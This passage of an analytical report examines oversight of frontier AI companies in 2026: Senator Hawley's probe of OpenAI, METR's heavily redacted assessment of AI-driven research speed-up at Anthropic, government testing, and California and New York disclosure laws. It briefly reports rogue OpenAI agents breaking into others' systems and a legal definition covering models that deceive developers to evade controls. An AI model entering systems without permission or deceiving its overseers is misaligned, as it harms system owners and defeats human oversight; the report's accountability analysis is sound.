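Josh Hawley's letter was potentially more serious for OpenAI, because he was in the majority and chaired a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee. He announced an investigation, asked 16 questions, and requested internal communications and records of OpenAI's policies by 1 October. Axios' *Scoop* reported his complaints that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and that the outside reviewers had too little access. According to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

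Hawley also cited Anthropic researchers who had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. That estimate may explain his urgency, but it is an opinion about the future that none of the documents he requested could confirm or refute. His request for internal communications was more useful, since it could reveal what staff said when they decided to let the tests continue.

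Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September, the day before his deadline. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Two months before the hearing, Altman had been willing to meet senators, according to *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models* (Rozen, 2026). Without him, senators had no one at the hearing to ask under oath why OpenAI had resumed its tests. Hawley focused on who should pay when an AI system causes damage, and his view was "if you break it, you pay for it".

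By early December, neither OpenAI's answers to Hawley nor any subpoena appeared to be public, though OpenAI may have answered in private. Hawley, unlike Casar, could seek a subpoena, but a Senate chair usually needs the agreement of the senior minority member or a committee vote to issue one. Democrats in both chambers were asking for much the same records, so party disagreement was probably not the main obstacle.

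The courts may get the records before Congress does. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI has called the suit "completely without merit". Fifteen states had already told OpenAI to preserve evidence, and California filed its own lawsuit in November. Any argument that OpenAI should have acted sooner would likely start with its published timeline. If a case goes forward, the plaintiffs can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce the logs and the staff messages from June, although the judge may keep them sealed.

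## Outside examiners and legal duties to disclose

METR and Redwood Research read OpenAI's transcripts because OpenAI agreed to share them. Anthropic had no comparable arrangement for its 2023 biology study. Gryphon's staff, whom Anthropic was paying, are the only outsiders known to have worked through those results. Since then, companies have let in more independent evaluators, the federal government has started testing models, and California and New York have passed disclosure laws. Anthropic also took on new legal duties in 2026, when it offered its shares to the public.

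### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised evaluators such as METR "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the unpublished material and publish their conclusions. By 20 October six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices, though the company could still make them redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

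METR had already spent two months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question that outsiders could hardly answer. This matters to legislators because the faster a company improves its models, the less time they have to respond to each one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked from 12 August to 29 October, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released. But Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to run those models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR therefore analysed Anthropic's measurements and made none of its own.

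METR published the result on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Some of the evidence is public. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other modelling choices, such as different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from every developer included, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or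 its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, but Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run.

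Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarized this as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The summary omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks, where METR's evidence was strongest.

### What the redactions hid

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In it, METR wrote that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also listed the important evidence that it could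 and could not discuss.

A reader learns what a group of specialists concluded after seeing the data, how unsure they were, and that they did not all agree. Anyone can dispute the benchmark analysis, but METR found the hidden evidence more persuasive, and an outsider can't judge whether that evidence deserved the weight METR gave it. METR wrote that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations", so another competent team might have looked at the same files and settled on 1.3. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

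Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary. In 2023 Anthropic withheld its biology results because they were dangerous. Protecting trade secrets is a different justification, although Anthropic could argue that helping its rivals go faster is also dangerous.

Outside examiners' reports are not always redacted this heavily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, they had removed nothing important to its conclusions. That report dealt with the risk from AI agents inside the companies, though, which probably reveals less about how to build a better model.

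METR's access was most useful where it could compare the public and private versions of a document. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a figure of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

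The public sentence was accurate because it matched Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to the threshold. There is no evidence that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and METR knew how the public and private versions differed only because Anthropic had shared the private one. Still, the public did not find out until November.

### The same access in 2023

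Anthropic's biology study would have been easier to examine than the speed of its research. An evaluator with the right training could have checked the questions and the marking and, without helping an attacker, published most of the figures that Anthropic left out. SecureBio would have been an obvious choice. It wrote the virology test on which Claude later beat the experts, and it now works with Anthropic as an evaluator. One of its employees had defended researchers who withhold dangerous evidence, so a committee might have wanted a known sceptic on the team as well.

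If the examination had taken eleven weeks, as METR's did, Anthropic would have had to give the evaluators access by early May for them to reach a conclusion before the hearing on 25 July. Under the terms METR accepted in 2026, Anthropic could also have removed those figures.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. On 4 December 2026 the company declined because disclosure could speed up other developers. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that this was a reason not to publish the report, but that Anthropic could still show it to his committee in confidence. He set a deadline of 11 December. His request is narrower than the US House Democrats' demand that OpenAI and Anthropic publish their logs, and harder to refuse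 on commercial grounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggested that Congress should also get the full report, by subpoenaing the company.

### Government testers

Government testers can have security clearances, and they don't need a company's permission to brief Congress on their own conclusions. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Because the agreements are voluntary, CAISI cannot force a company to hand over a model or the results of the company's own tests.

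CAISI has published some of its findings, including its evaluation of DeepSeek's safeguards. In 2023 such a body could have put Gryphon's questions to Claude, had government biologists grade the answers, and told the senators privately what it found. But the government did not announce the institute until that November, more than three months after Amodei testified.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, provides a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models before release. That month the government also acted on an undisclosed finding of its own. On 12 June the Department of Commerce, citing a national security concern, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Later accounts described the finding as a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched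 both models off for everyone within hours. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days of private negotiation.

On 3 August five Democratic senators sent the officials responsible a letter containing nine questions (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). They asked, among other things, what standards the government used to decide that a model was dangerous, whether independent experts could take part in its benchmarking, how a company could submit technical evidence in its defence, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The senators complained of "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

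These questions were better than any a senator had asked Anthropic about its biology study. More was also at stake, because the government's finding had shut down a product worldwide. The senators were less careful with their own evidence. To show that the suspension had helped China, they wrote that a Chinese laboratory's share price had "roughly" doubled afterwards, but they didn't name the laboratory or give dates. In early November, the news site The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

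A test under the framework could have checked Amodei's claim about the models of 2023, though not his forecast about later ones. It would also have given Congress evidence from a source that held no shares in Anthropic. But if officials keep both their standards and their results secret, everyone else has to trust the government instead of the company.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

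| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model | Their safety protocols |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report to the state within 72 hours |
| Staff | Protection for employees who work on serious safety risks | No special protection, but the state's general whistleblower law applies |
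| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 also forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. This is stricter than the federal false statements law, because the state need not prove that the speaker knew the statement was false, and a literally true statement can still be misleading. The act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

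The act would probably not have applied to Amodei's testimony, even if it had been in force in July 2023. Anthropic's revenue was far below $500 million, and its models had probably used less computing power than the act requires. The prohibition also covers only statements about a developer's own models, and his forecast was about future models in general, including those of other companies. Anthropic could have argued that he spoke in good faith because expert findings supported him. The strongest argument against Anthropic would have been that he left the condition about safeguards out of his spoken remarks, though it could have replied that senators had the written version. It might also have argued that a state cannot penalise testimony to Congress.

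The duty to publish would have been more useful. Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023, two weeks before the hearing. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish, by the time it releases a new frontier model, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which it used outside evaluators. Had the law applied then, the senators could have read that summary before Amodei testified. But the act does not specify a sample size, a scoring scale or a baseline, so a sentence about models filling in some steps "incompletely and unreliably" might have met the requirement.

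SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk comes closer to requiring a baseline. It covers a model that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in ways that include giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. It excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in a substantially similar form. A company that reports a biological risk under the law therefore has a reason to find out what the same person could have found with a search engine.

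Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The attorney general could later compare the two versions, much as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. If this rule had applied when Anthropic testified in July 2023, the company would have had to keep the full results of its biology assessment until mid-2028, well past the end of the forecast.

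Incident reports are confidential, but California may share them with the federal government, and Congress might be able to obtain them that way. The definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only in certain circumstances. It is uncertain whether the break-ins of July 2026 would qualify. A worrying test result, like the one Amodei described, does not count as an incident.

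The two states also treat staff differently. SB 53 protects safety staff who take serious concerns to the attorney general, a "federal authority" or certain people inside the company, but it does not specify whether a congressional committee counts as a federal authority. New York's general whistleblower law names Congress and covers former employees, so someone in William Saunders's position could rely on it more easily if it applied to their job. The federal bill on AI whistleblowers would settle the question nationwide if it passed.

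The RAISE Act would not have covered Anthropic in 2023 either, because the company's revenue was below the threshold. But the act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. That office will be more like the bank supervisors Amodei mentioned than METR is, because its authority comes from the state.

### A claim to investors

On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Five days earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold.

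Like Amodei's in 2023, this finding was not public, but Anthropic reported it under much stricter law. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue over a registration statement that contains a false statement of material fact or leaves out a fact needed to keep it from misleading. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have reason to ask for the evidence before the document goes out. To convict a witness of lying to Congress, a prosecutor must prove that the witness did so knowingly, and nobody checks testimony this way beforehand.

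The difference is greatest for opinions and forecasts. Prosecutors gave up on charging the tobacco executives over what they said they "believed". In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about how the company reached it. An investor who read that Anthropic saw a "substantial risk" within two to three years could ask whether the company had compared its model with a search engine, and a company that did not disclose the gap might have to defend the omission in court. Since 1995, Congress has protected many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings.

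Securities law would still have done little for the senators in 2023. Anthropic was a private company and had filed no registration statement. The law also protects buyers of shares, so it covers only claims that matter to the share price. A mistaken estimate of biological risk might never affect that price. Investors may even welcome a claim that worries legislators, such as the claim that AI is speeding up a company's research.

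Now that the public can buy Anthropic's shares, investors who lose money because an executive misled a committee may be able to sue, though they would have to prove that the executive was at least reckless. The 1995 protection could apply to a spoken forecast, but only if the speaker warned that results might differ and referred listeners to a written document explaining why. Amodei's written statement in 2023 included the condition about safeguards, and a lawyer advising him today would want him to mention it when he spoke.

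### Secrets, cost and dependence

The companies' strongest objection to outside examination is that it spreads their secrets, since an evaluator that works with several developers holds information about all of them. METR (2026) said it limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them by codename. It also disclosed two attacks on its systems that year. In March, thieves stole a key that gave them paid use of public models. In May, attackers probed its network and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The May attempt gives companies some reason to limit what they hand over, but it better supports improving an evaluator's security, or having the evaluator read the files on the company's own computers, than withholding a percentage from the public.

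The burden of an outside assessment is a weaker objection for a large company. METR's assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's time, not counting the hours Anthropic's staff spent answering questions. That much work would be harder for a small developer, which is one reason both states put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A computing-power threshold can still miss a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply.

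The evaluators' dependence on the companies is a harder objection to answer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. He noted that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have to withdraw. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it accepts free use of models from Anthropic and other developers. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they examine.

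METR has criticised Anthropic more sharply than an evaluator that only wanted to be invited back would have. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", and criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. It disagreed with the company again in November. But METR also wrote, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave the non-public evidence out of that report. Only someone who had seen the evidence could answer that question, and readers of the report had no one besides METR to ask.
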